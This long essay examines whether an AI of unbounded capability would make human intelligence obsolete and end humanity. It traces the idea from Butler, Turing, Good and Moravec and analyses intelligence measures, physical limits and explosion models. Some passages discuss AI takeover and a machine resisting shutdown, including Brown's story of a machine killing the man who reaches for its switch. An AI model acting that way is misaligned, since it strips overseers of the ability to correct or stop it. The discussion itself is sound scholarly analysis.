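# Would an artificial intelligence of unlimited capability make human intelligence obsolete, and would people survive it?

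## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) means both machines that do things people do by thinking and the field that builds them. Writers worried about such machines long before anyone could make one, and part of the worry was that people would have nothing left to contribute. The most extreme version starts from an imaginary machine that holds all the intelligence in the universe. The argument is that all other minds, including human ones, would be useless beside it and would therefore disappear. The usual reply is that people have something distinctive and can keep it by cooperating with machines.

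The claim combines two separate questions, whether anyone would still need human thinking and whether people would still be alive. People can go on living when nobody depends on their work, as many retired people do. It therefore takes a further argument to conclude that people would die out because they were no longer needed, and those who make the claim usually leave most of that argument out.

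### Some terms

The claim concerns a limiting case, a machine of unbounded capability, which is at least as good as any other mind or group of minds at every task. Nobody has built one, and perhaps nobody can. Most of the literature concerns two less capable kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person across most mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people, including large groups of experts, in virtually every domain. Wikipedia gives a slightly weaker definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which requires only that a mind far outdo human beings at thinking in almost every field that matters. Under either definition, a superintelligence might not far outdo people in every field, and a more intelligent machine could still exist.

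Compute is the computing power available to run or train AI. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. It is separate from capability, so a system can be highly capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

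### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim looks like this:

1. A machine of unbounded capability is possible.
2. It would do everything that human intelligence does, at least as well.
3. Whatever a machine matches at everything is obsolete.
4. Obsolescence leads to elimination.
5. So people do not survive.

Whether (1) is true depends on how one measures intelligence and on what physics permits. Strictly, (1) must also include the claim that someone builds the machine, since a machine that is merely possible can't eliminate anyone. Step (2) then follows almost automatically, because it more or less repeats the definition of the machine. The only way to resist it is to find something human intelligence does that is not a task. Keeping a promise to a friend might be an example, because a machine cannot keep someone else's promise, however reliably it keeps its own.

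The argument then depends on (3) and (4), which both use the ambiguous word "obsolete". Step (3) is easy to accept if the word means something mild, such as "no longer the best at this", but (4) is plausible only if it means something much worse. An argument that switches between these senses doesn't prove its conclusion, even if each step looks plausible alone. The subject also changes from what human intelligence does, in (2) and (3), to whether human beings live, in (5).

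The commentator Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, complains that people leap from the idea that AI could become far more intelligent than humans to the idea that it may exterminate them, as though the steps between were self-evident. Steps (3) and (4) are one attempt to fill that gap. Kornetzke considers another, in which a machine wants things incompatible with what people want and sees people as a threat because they could shut it down. Its motive to act against people would come from their ability to affect it, rather than from their uselessness.

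Even if (4) is false, it doesn't follow that people are safe. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That forecast doesn't depend on AI having unlimited capability.

The cooperative reply accepts that the machine may be very good and denies either (3) or (4). Someone who denies (3) thinks that people working with the machine still add something, so they are not obsolete. Someone who denies (4) can concede that people add nothing but hold that human qualities last anyway, because the machine, or the people who direct it, keep to an arrangement that protects them. Evidence for one version is not evidence for the other, since the first is a prediction about what human help is worth and the second depends on how the stronger party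 behaves.

### Where the claim came from

No one person seems to have invented the extreme claim. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophe and concluded that they grew and changed over many decades as people passed them on. The parts of the numbered argument appeared at different dates, and the person who supplied one part often rejected the next.

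The timeline opens in 1863 with a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, from Samuel Butler, then a young Englishman in New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machines as a new kingdom of life and argued that people were creating their own successors and would in the course of ages become "the inferior race". This is close to (3), but Butler did not go on to claim (4). He thought that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off tame than wild. People mostly treat their animals kindly, he argued, and machines would have reason to treat people kindly too, since they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring.

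The second of those reasons holds only until machines can build and repair one another without people, and Butler grants in his letter that they may eventually learn to reproduce without help. A machine of unlimited capability would be at least as good as people at building and mending machines, so it would not keep people for that work. Kindness is also a weaker reason than it seems, because the horses, dogs and sheep in Butler's comparison are mostly animals that people have a use for.

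Butler's letter also contains (4), in the case where it is most convincing. Butler writes that watches may one day replace clocks altogether, and that clocks will then go extinct like the dinosaurs. This is right, because clocks are made only when somebody wants them, so they will disappear once nobody does. People are not produced to meet a demand, so (4) holds for them only if something else eliminates them or cuts off what they live on.

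In the letter, Butler then calls for "war to the death" against every machine, which seems inconsistent with his prediction that machines will treat people kindly. Perhaps he objects to servitude even when it is comfortable. John Osborne writes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later used the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and that Darwin took offence.

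In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to overtake people fairly soon after getting started, and at some stage "to take control". He had *Erewhon* in mind, almost eighty years after it came out. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951: even if people kept the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should as a species "feel greatly humbled". Turing foresaw a loss of control and a loss of pride, both of which people could survive.

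Fiction was quicker to imagine machines destroying humanity. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), as Muehlhauser summarises it, robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race except for one survivor. The idea of a single machine that holds all knowledge appears most clearly in *Answer* (1954), a story of a few hundred words by the American writer Fredric Brown. Telltale Books' page on the story traces it to *Angels and Spaceships*, a collection published that September. Engineers connect the computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets in the universe into one machine with the knowledge of every galaxy. They ask it whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is. One of them leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

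This machine is, or very nearly is, the one in the extreme claim, but the man's death doesn't illustrate (4). He dies because he is about to turn the machine off, and he is the only person in the scene who is still a danger to it. The trillions of people watching are presumably just as obsolete, but they are still alive when the story ends.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, gave the claim a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence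 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares the process to a rocket that launches another rocket.

Good inferred that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. This claim about obsolescence is limited to inventing. It means that nobody would *need* to invent, but leaves open whether anybody still would, or what else people might do with their time. Good also defined the machine by comparison with one clever person at a time. Requiring a machine of unbounded capability to match every group of minds as well is a much stronger requirement.

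Good also set a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI, that people who quote the passage tend to omit this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening, where Good writes that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. With both restored, the paper reads as hopeful, but with a serious worry. Good seems to have expected that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it.

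Good wrote about the subject several times and did not settle on one view. In a 1959 text that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that the outcome could be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important point was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined machines linked so tightly that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition, ideally with the United Nations in charge. Good wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" and guessed that the date would be 1978.

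An editor's note at the end of that chapter contains one of the earlier denials of (2). The editor suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields, because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor was thinking of psychical research, and that association hasn't helped the point's reputation. But the point isn't silly, because having a certain kind of experience might provide information that a machine without the experience would lack.

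Muehlhauser's timeline also records that by 1970 Good was considering a future where machines took over and people "became redundant and ultimately extinct". This goes from (3) to (5), but the remark was conditional, and Good gave no reason why extinction should follow from redundancy. In 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat found among a friend's papers, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the old opening sentence ought to be "extinction". Good's reason was that international competition would leave rival countries unable to stop themselves, and so unable to prevent the machines from taking over. This pessimism rested on what people would do to one another in a race, not on (4).

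### Machine heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to asserting the whole argument. In *Mind Children* (1988), he looked forward to robots that could carry on human culture, including building more robots, without human beings. Human DNA would then be "out of a job". A decade later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he set out the steps. Robots will outperform people and so displace them from essential roles, and then: "Rather quickly, they could displace us from existence." Moravec was not much alarmed, because he saw the machines as humanity's children and thought decent parents "bow out" when they can no longer contribute. He thought that, with planning, people might first arrange a comfortable retirement, looked after by "tame" superintelligences, while the future belonged to wild ones.

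The comparison with children makes (4) sound natural because parents usually die before their children. But they die because their bodies wear out, whether or not their children have overtaken them at everything. Without ageing, the comparison leaves only a view about what people *ought* to do once they are surpassed, which is not a forecast. Some people do think AI should inherit the world. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers saw this view in an October post by Elon Musk, which described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one).

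Moravec's picture also appears in the Union of International Associations' online encyclopedia of world problems, in an entry titled *Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence*. The entry sets out a claim and a counter-claim. The claim is that once machines are as intelligent as humans, they will take over and either destroy humanity or reduce it to something like slavery, and that people who doubt this are being unrealistic. It doesn't mention unlimited intelligence or explain why machines that match people would go on to destroy them. Its second paragraph repeats, nearly word for word and without credit, a passage from Moravec's book about a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which Moravec presented as good news.

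The counter-claim is that humanity's artificial children will grow up to face the larger universe, and that people will benefit from their labours for a time and then "silently fade away". This is Moravec's comfortable retirement again. It disputes the violence and the timetable but accepts (5), so both sides of the entry agree that people will disappear. Neither side gives the cooperative reply, in which people are still there at the end.

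Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise these ideas, is often grouped with Moravec, but the two differ on who humanity's heirs will be. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil argues that human intelligence, though not necessarily in biological form, will grow powerful enough to decide the fate of the cosmos. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) expects "our intelligence" to saturate the matter and energy in this part of the universe. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that people will get there by merging with machines, extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and reaching a point of profound change around 2045. If he is right, human intelligence would not become obsolete, because it would be part of the intelligence that fills the universe. Whether people survived would then depend on whether the merged beings were still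 the same people.

The two men's books prompted a symposium at Indiana University in March 1999, subtitled "The End of Humanity?". Gary Chapman covered it for the Los Angeles Times in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* and was more impressed by the critics. The philosopher John Searle objected that brains work with meanings while computers only follow instructions. He may be right, but (2) concerns what the machine does, and a machine could match every human performance without understanding any of them. The organiser, Rob Kling, asked who would build such machines. Chapman took his point to be that industry wants machines for narrow jobs and has very little demand for general superintelligence. That was reasonable in 1999, but MIRI notes that the leading AI companies now say they want systems general enough to do anything a person can.

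An early form of the cooperative reply comes from someone who took extinction seriously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) objected that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening one. But he also recommended intelligence amplification, or improving the combination of person and computer instead of the computer alone. He wanted mixed teams in chess tournaments, artists working jointly with graphics programs, and decision systems that took guidance from their users as well as giving it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He saw amplification as a second route to superhuman intelligence, probably easier than building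 it from nothing, and one that would make people part of that intelligence.

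## What unlimited intelligence could mean, and what limits it

Step (1) is the claim that a machine of unbounded capability is possible. Whether that is true depends on what "all the intelligence in the universe" means. The phrase is misleading because it suggests that intelligence, like gold, exists in a fixed amount that one owner could collect until nobody else had any.

"Unlimited intelligence" could mean at least three things. A machine might have the highest possible score on some scale of intelligence. It might be able to do whatever all existing minds could do together, like the machine in Brown's story that links the computers of every populated planet. Or it might control all the matter and energy that anyone could use for computing, which is close to what Kurzweil expects of "our intelligence".

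An AI that gets the top score doesn't make anyone else less capable, just as a sprinter who breaks the world record doesn't make the other runners slower. Matching the sum of all minds wouldn't make people less capable either, because copying a skill leaves the original in place. A machine that learns surgery by watching a surgeon may take some of the surgeon's patients, but the surgeon can still operate. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists perfect copying among the advantages of digital minds. Whoever runs such a system can duplicate everything it has learned without taking anything from the first copy.

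Matter and energy are different because two computers cannot use the same kilogram of matter at once, and people need matter and energy to live. Only under this reading would anyone be deprived of something, and it concerns owning resources rather than being intelligent. A machine could have the top score and own very little, though whether it would then try to get more is a separate question.

The sum of all human minds is large but finite, so a machine might well match it. Genewein and colleagues set a lower, though still very high, bar for superintelligence. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They prefer this to a stricter test, under which adding people to the system would make no difference to its results. They also estimate that effective compute, which counts better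 algorithms as well as more and faster chips, is growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, so someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people. But the trend may not last, and a billion copies of a mediocre scientist might produce mostly mediocre science.

Controlling literally all matter and energy is impossible because the universe is expanding, and nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach some of the galaxies visible through telescopes. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way alone, so a machine that filled it would be less like a single mind than a civilisation whose members communicate very slowly. Brown's machine spans the universe and answers its question at once, which the speed of light would rule out if the whole machine had to contribute.

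### A scale of intelligence

The top-score reading needs a scale. The best-developed one comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

The terms are:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that gives its next action after any history of actions and observations.
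- ν is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment and a stock market is another.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(ν) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(ν)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

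Υ is a weighted total of how well the agent does in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more. It can never reach 1, because some environments give no reward no matter what the agent does. On this scale, "unlimited" intelligence can only mean the highest achievable score.

Hutter had already described the agent that gets this score, which he named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and assigns higher initial probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities with each observation using Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores only when it expects the information gained to increase that reward.

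Nobody can build AIXI. Running it would mean considering infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no computer can work out K for every environment. However, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Their proof uses an agent that follows a finite table of AIXI's actions and then behaves arbitrarily. Because later rewards count for less and less, an agent with a long enough table scores almost as well as AIXI.

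This does not show how to build the machine, because whoever wrote the table would already have to know AIXI's moves. But it bears on (1), because for each computable machine another scores higher, so none has the top score. If everything in physics is computable, which is a widely accepted conjecture, nobody could build a machine with the highest possible intelligence on this scale.

### Why the ranking is not fixed

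K depends on the language in which the programs are written, or formally on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters for Υ, although people often treat it as harmless because adding an interpreter of fixed length is enough to translate between any two such machines. An interpreter of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

A toy case with two environments shows the problem. If the first environment's program is one bit shorter than the second's, the first environment gets twice the weight, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. On another reference machine, the second program might be shorter, which would give the second environment the larger weight.

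| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Score with weights 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

A is more intelligent on one machine and B on the other, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter show that the full measure has this problem in an extreme form. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy very nearly the top score. Another reference machine makes AIXI stupid. It gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that starts out believing in this world will follow the rule, however silly, as long as doing so brings some reward. It never finds out that rewards would continue if it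 broke the rule, because trying looks too dangerous.

Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but they point out that nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. The best-known attempt relied on a kind of average over all the machines, which turned out not to exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" of intelligence.

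Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to weighting environments by simplicity at all. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The two economists point to rules for choosing under uncertainty that need no weights. One compares worst cases, and in the toy example it favours B, whose worst result is 0.4 against 0.2 for A. Another compares how far each agent falls short of the best result available in each environment. A falls short by at most 0.6 and B by at most 0.5, so this rule also favours B. Someone who accepted the first set of weights would still prefer A, and decision theory doesn't determine which choice is right.

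The ranking of A and B can flip only because each is better than the other somewhere. An agent that scored 0.95 and 0.9 would beat both of them under any weights and under both of the economists' rules. So if a machine were better than people at everything, we could say it was more intelligent without first choosing a reference machine.

It is logically impossible for a machine to be at least as good as every other possible mind at every possible task, however well it is engineered. Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a machine and a person would act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever to whoever does what the person would have done, and nothing to anyone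 else, so the person does better there.

This offers people little comfort, since the environment in question in effect rewards being a particular person. Genewein and colleagues mention the natural fix, which is to count only tasks of current or future human interest. A strict version gives up many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees, but it removes the contradiction and turns (1) into a more modest claim about tasks that somebody cares about.

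It is not clear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are correct. Intelligence in general has no agreed unit, so large multiples of it should not impress anyone until they know what quantity is being multiplied.

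### Physical limits

Apart from problems of definition, Genewein and colleagues list limits on what any superintelligence could do. These come from physics, the time that experiments and building take, missing information, the difficulty of certain computations, and logic. Such a limit helps people only if it stops machines near the human level or if people are exempt from it.

The physical limits on computing are far above the human level. Bremermann's limit, the greatest rate at which a given mass could process information, is the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, or about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. A brain weighs a little over a kilogram, and common estimates of its computing power are around 10^15 operations per second, which is about 35 orders of magnitude lower. The estimates for the brain vary by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, and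 an operation is not quite the same as a bit, but neither problem makes much difference to a gap of that size.

Energy sets a tighter limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. At 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses, a computer could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which is still several million times the usual estimate for the brain. A machine can also use far more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as 50 million brains.

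These figures measure computation, and intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, and that the big gains have come from better search methods. So 35 orders of magnitude more computation might increase useful capability by much less than that. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains ran out at the level of human brains, which had to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy from food.

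A more serious obstacle is the time things take in the real world. If a drug is supposed to add ten years to people's lives, a trial that checks this directly takes more than ten years, however clever the person or machine that designed it. Simulating human bodies well enough would make the trial unnecessary, but nobody knows how far that is possible. Factories and power stations also take time to build. Limits like these could slow a superintelligence down a great deal, which is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine transforms the world within days. But human scientists have to wait for the same trials, so a machine that wasted fewer of them would still be ahead.

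### Missing information and chaos

No amount of intelligence can extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. Dominitz and Manski work this out for missing data. Suppose 60% of the people surveyed answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those say yes. That is 30% of everyone surveyed. The other 40% might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yeses could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Surveying ten times as many people doesn't narrow this range if 40% still don't answer. Election polls in the United States now commonly get replies from fewer than 2% of the people they approach, so without further assumptions we can learn almost nothing from them.

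The same problem affects medicine, where researchers can't observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't take. Randomised trials get around this when everyone follows instructions and nobody drops out, which is rare.

Dominitz and Manski argue that only two things help when some people don't answer: a different kind of data, such as tax records for people who won't state their income, or assumptions about those people. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable answers. They doubt that AI of the current type will handle this better than people do, because it requires judging which assumptions are realistic, and they see no sign that such systems are good at that. They may be right about particular systems, but this is not a limit on machines in general. If the evidence only narrows an answer to between 30% and 70%, people face the same range as machines.

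People have one advantage over a machine in what they know about themselves. A man who refuses to state his income knows what it is, and a machine without access to his records might have to ask him. People could therefore remain useful as sources of information about themselves, though this is a much smaller role than thinking and lasts only as long as the machine has no other way to find out.

Chaos limits prediction even when almost nothing is missing. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a tiny mistake about today becomes a large one later. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how far ahead anyone can predict:

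T = (1/λ) × log(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the error in the first measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Better measurement extends the forecast very little, because the forecast's length grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy. Suppose errors double every two days, which is roughly right for weather. A million is about 2^20, so instruments a million times as accurate delay the same error by 20 doublings, which adds 40 days to the forecast. Another 40 days would require another factor of a million, and an extra year would require measurements about 10^55 times as accurate as the original ones.

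This limit is about as firm as any on intelligence, and it rules out a machine that foresees everything, but not much else. Chaos makes it impossible to say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but anyone can say that July will be warmer than January. Control is also often easier than prediction. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of the weather outside.

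### Limits that fell and limits that appeared

Computer scientists have long believed that some problems are too hard for any method, however clever its inventor. Most of these beliefs are unproven, and an important one turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

The puzzle 3-SAT gives a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a value, true or false, for each of three variables, and holds if at least one of them has that value. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies the whole list. A proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one seems hard because n variables allow 2^n combinations. P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, is whether every problem with easily checked answers also has a fast method for finding them. If 3-SAT has such a method, then all these problems do.

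The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. This is a stronger claim than that 3-SAT has no fast method, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. If the hypothesis were true, each added variable would multiply the work by some fixed factor, however many there already were. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows a little more slowly than n, in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n). The factor per added variable therefore falls towards 1, and the hypothesis is false. The method came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and other researchers soon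 posted simpler proofs.

Experts had not expected this. Ten years earlier, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed several such assumptions, including a stronger form of this hypothesis that has now been disproved too. He granted that nobody could be completely confident in them but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The grounds for such beliefs were often weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints an unpublished 2024 note about why people thought certain problems had no faster methods. The first reason given for each problem is that many people had tried and failed, which admittedly, as the note puts it, "is not mathematical evidence". Their failure is even weaker evidence that a better mathematician than any of them would also fail.

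The refutation changes almost nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method does nothing cleverer than try every combination until a puzzle has around 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains something like 2^266 atoms, so a computer made of all of them couldn't store a puzzle large enough for the method to help. The method also gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

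In this case a theoretical limit disappeared without giving any machine a new practical ability. More often, machines gain practical abilities while the theoretical limit remains. Genewein and colleagues observe that such limits usually concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. Fortnow goes further in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He argues that the world is getting most of the benefits once expected only from a proof that P equals NP, and he asks what such a proof would now make possible apart from breaking codes.

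Limits can also appear where people expected none. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, or matrices, takes about n^3 arithmetic operations by the method taught in schools. Over decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to fall to 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes almost as few steps as writing them down. In October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an independent account of it. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

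When very large matrices double in size, multiplying them takes 8 times as much work with the school method and about 4.8 times as much with the new one. Many mathematicians had hoped for a method that would take only 4 times as much. OpenAI's proof shows that no method can achieve this, including any that a more intelligent machine might devise. AI found both the faster method and the proof that it can't be improved much further. The limit applies to people too, so it gives them no advantage over machines.

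P versus NP is still open, and the conjecture that P ≠ NP has better support than the hypothesis that fell. A fast method for 3-SAT would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the October results brought an answer no closer. He adds that OpenAI's system solved 372 major open problems in one release, but these were under 10% of the problems it had received. So there is plenty that current systems can't do. Fortnow believes that P versus NP will need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for him within five years.

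### Limits from logic

The oldest and most secure limits come from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Alan Turing proved a few years later that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. More computing power doesn't remove either limit. Ganguly combines Gödel's result with chaos to argue that no computable agent can work out in general how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The argument is only a sketch, but the idea is plausible, and it suggests that even a very capable machine would sometimes have to guess how reliable its predictions are.

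Logic is the only area where people have seriously claimed an exemption. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate. If so, human minds might be able to do something that computers can't. Most researchers don't accept this, and the proposal alone wouldn't exempt people from (2). Someone would also have to show that the special physics helps with a task, and no mathematician has yet settled a question by a method that computers provably can't match. Even then, engineers might learn to build machines that use the same physics, since on this view brains are physical objects that already use it.

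### Growth that runs to infinity

Good's intelligence explosion might seem to lead to unlimited intelligence regardless of these details. If each machine designs a better one, perhaps nothing stops the process. Some mathematical models of it reach infinity on a definite date.

In a common model, capability A grows at a rate of kA^r, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential, which is fast, but A never becomes infinite. If r is even slightly more than 1, A becomes infinite after a finite time. Ord describes a case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. Because the researchers are computers, they now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times keep halving and add up to four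 years, by which point the computers are infinitely fast.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity in a finite time. He calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. If it never drops below some minimum, even a microsecond, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period. Each improvement adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite too. He proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into that time, and the improvements add up without limit.

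The size of each improvement has little effect on whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, capability stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies it by a huge and rapidly growing number. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, capability reaches infinity even if each generation adds only 1/n. Real generation times can't shrink like this indefinitely. Designing a new way to make chips can take decades, and training a large model takes months. Some steps, such as rewriting the software around a model, take only seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

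Even if a model of growth breaks down before infinity, the growth up to that point can be enormous. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a day. The first ten or so doublings take almost four years and make the computers about a thousand times faster. After that, their speed doubles once a day, which is ordinary exponential growth, and in another month they are a billion times faster again. At that rate, a computer that began with the processing power of a brain would reach Bremermann's limit in about four months. In practice, energy, heat and the supply of chips would stop it much earlier.

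Ord expects growth to level off eventually and lists several possible ceilings. The highest are the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unfair game. Resources come next, since the solar system has only one star and most of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion are very far away. Lower ceilings come from silicon chips, neural networks, and skills for which there is too little training data. An intelligence explosion could stall at any of these ceilings, or earlier because of a weakness in the system that started it. The resulting machine would therefore not necessarily be all-knowing.

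Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. For this time to be infinite, the system only requires a 100% success rate on a certain range of tasks, and a calculator comes close to that for arithmetic.

So (1) is false if "unbounded" is meant literally. But the argument doesn't need the literal version, because a machine that was better than people at every task they care about would outclass them just as thoroughly, and no known limit rules that out. Whether anyone will build such a machine is uncertain, and some of the lower ceilings might hold for a long time. Most of the limits also apply to people, though, and the physical ones are so far above human ability that a machine could stop well short of them and still be far more capable than people.

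## Five meanings of "obsolete"

According to (3), something is obsolete if a machine matches it at everything. Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and says it always depends on a standard. A thirty-year-old computer may run as well as it ever did and still be fine for typing letters, but it is obsolete because newer computers do far more and it no longer works with current software. So anyone who calls human beings obsolete has to specify what people are no longer good enough for. There are at least five answers.

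| Meaning | A group of people is this if |
|---|---|
| Outperformed | the machine gets better results than they do at the same task |
| Redundant | the machine gets the same results with their help as without it |
| Unprofitable | the most that anyone will pay for their work is less than they need to live on |
| Powerless | nothing they want, say or do changes any important decision |
| Worthless | nothing is lost, for them or for anyone else, if they suffer or die |

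Observation or experiment could settle the first four. Whether someone is worthless is partly a moral question, but one can at least check whether they have experiences and plans they would lose by dying.

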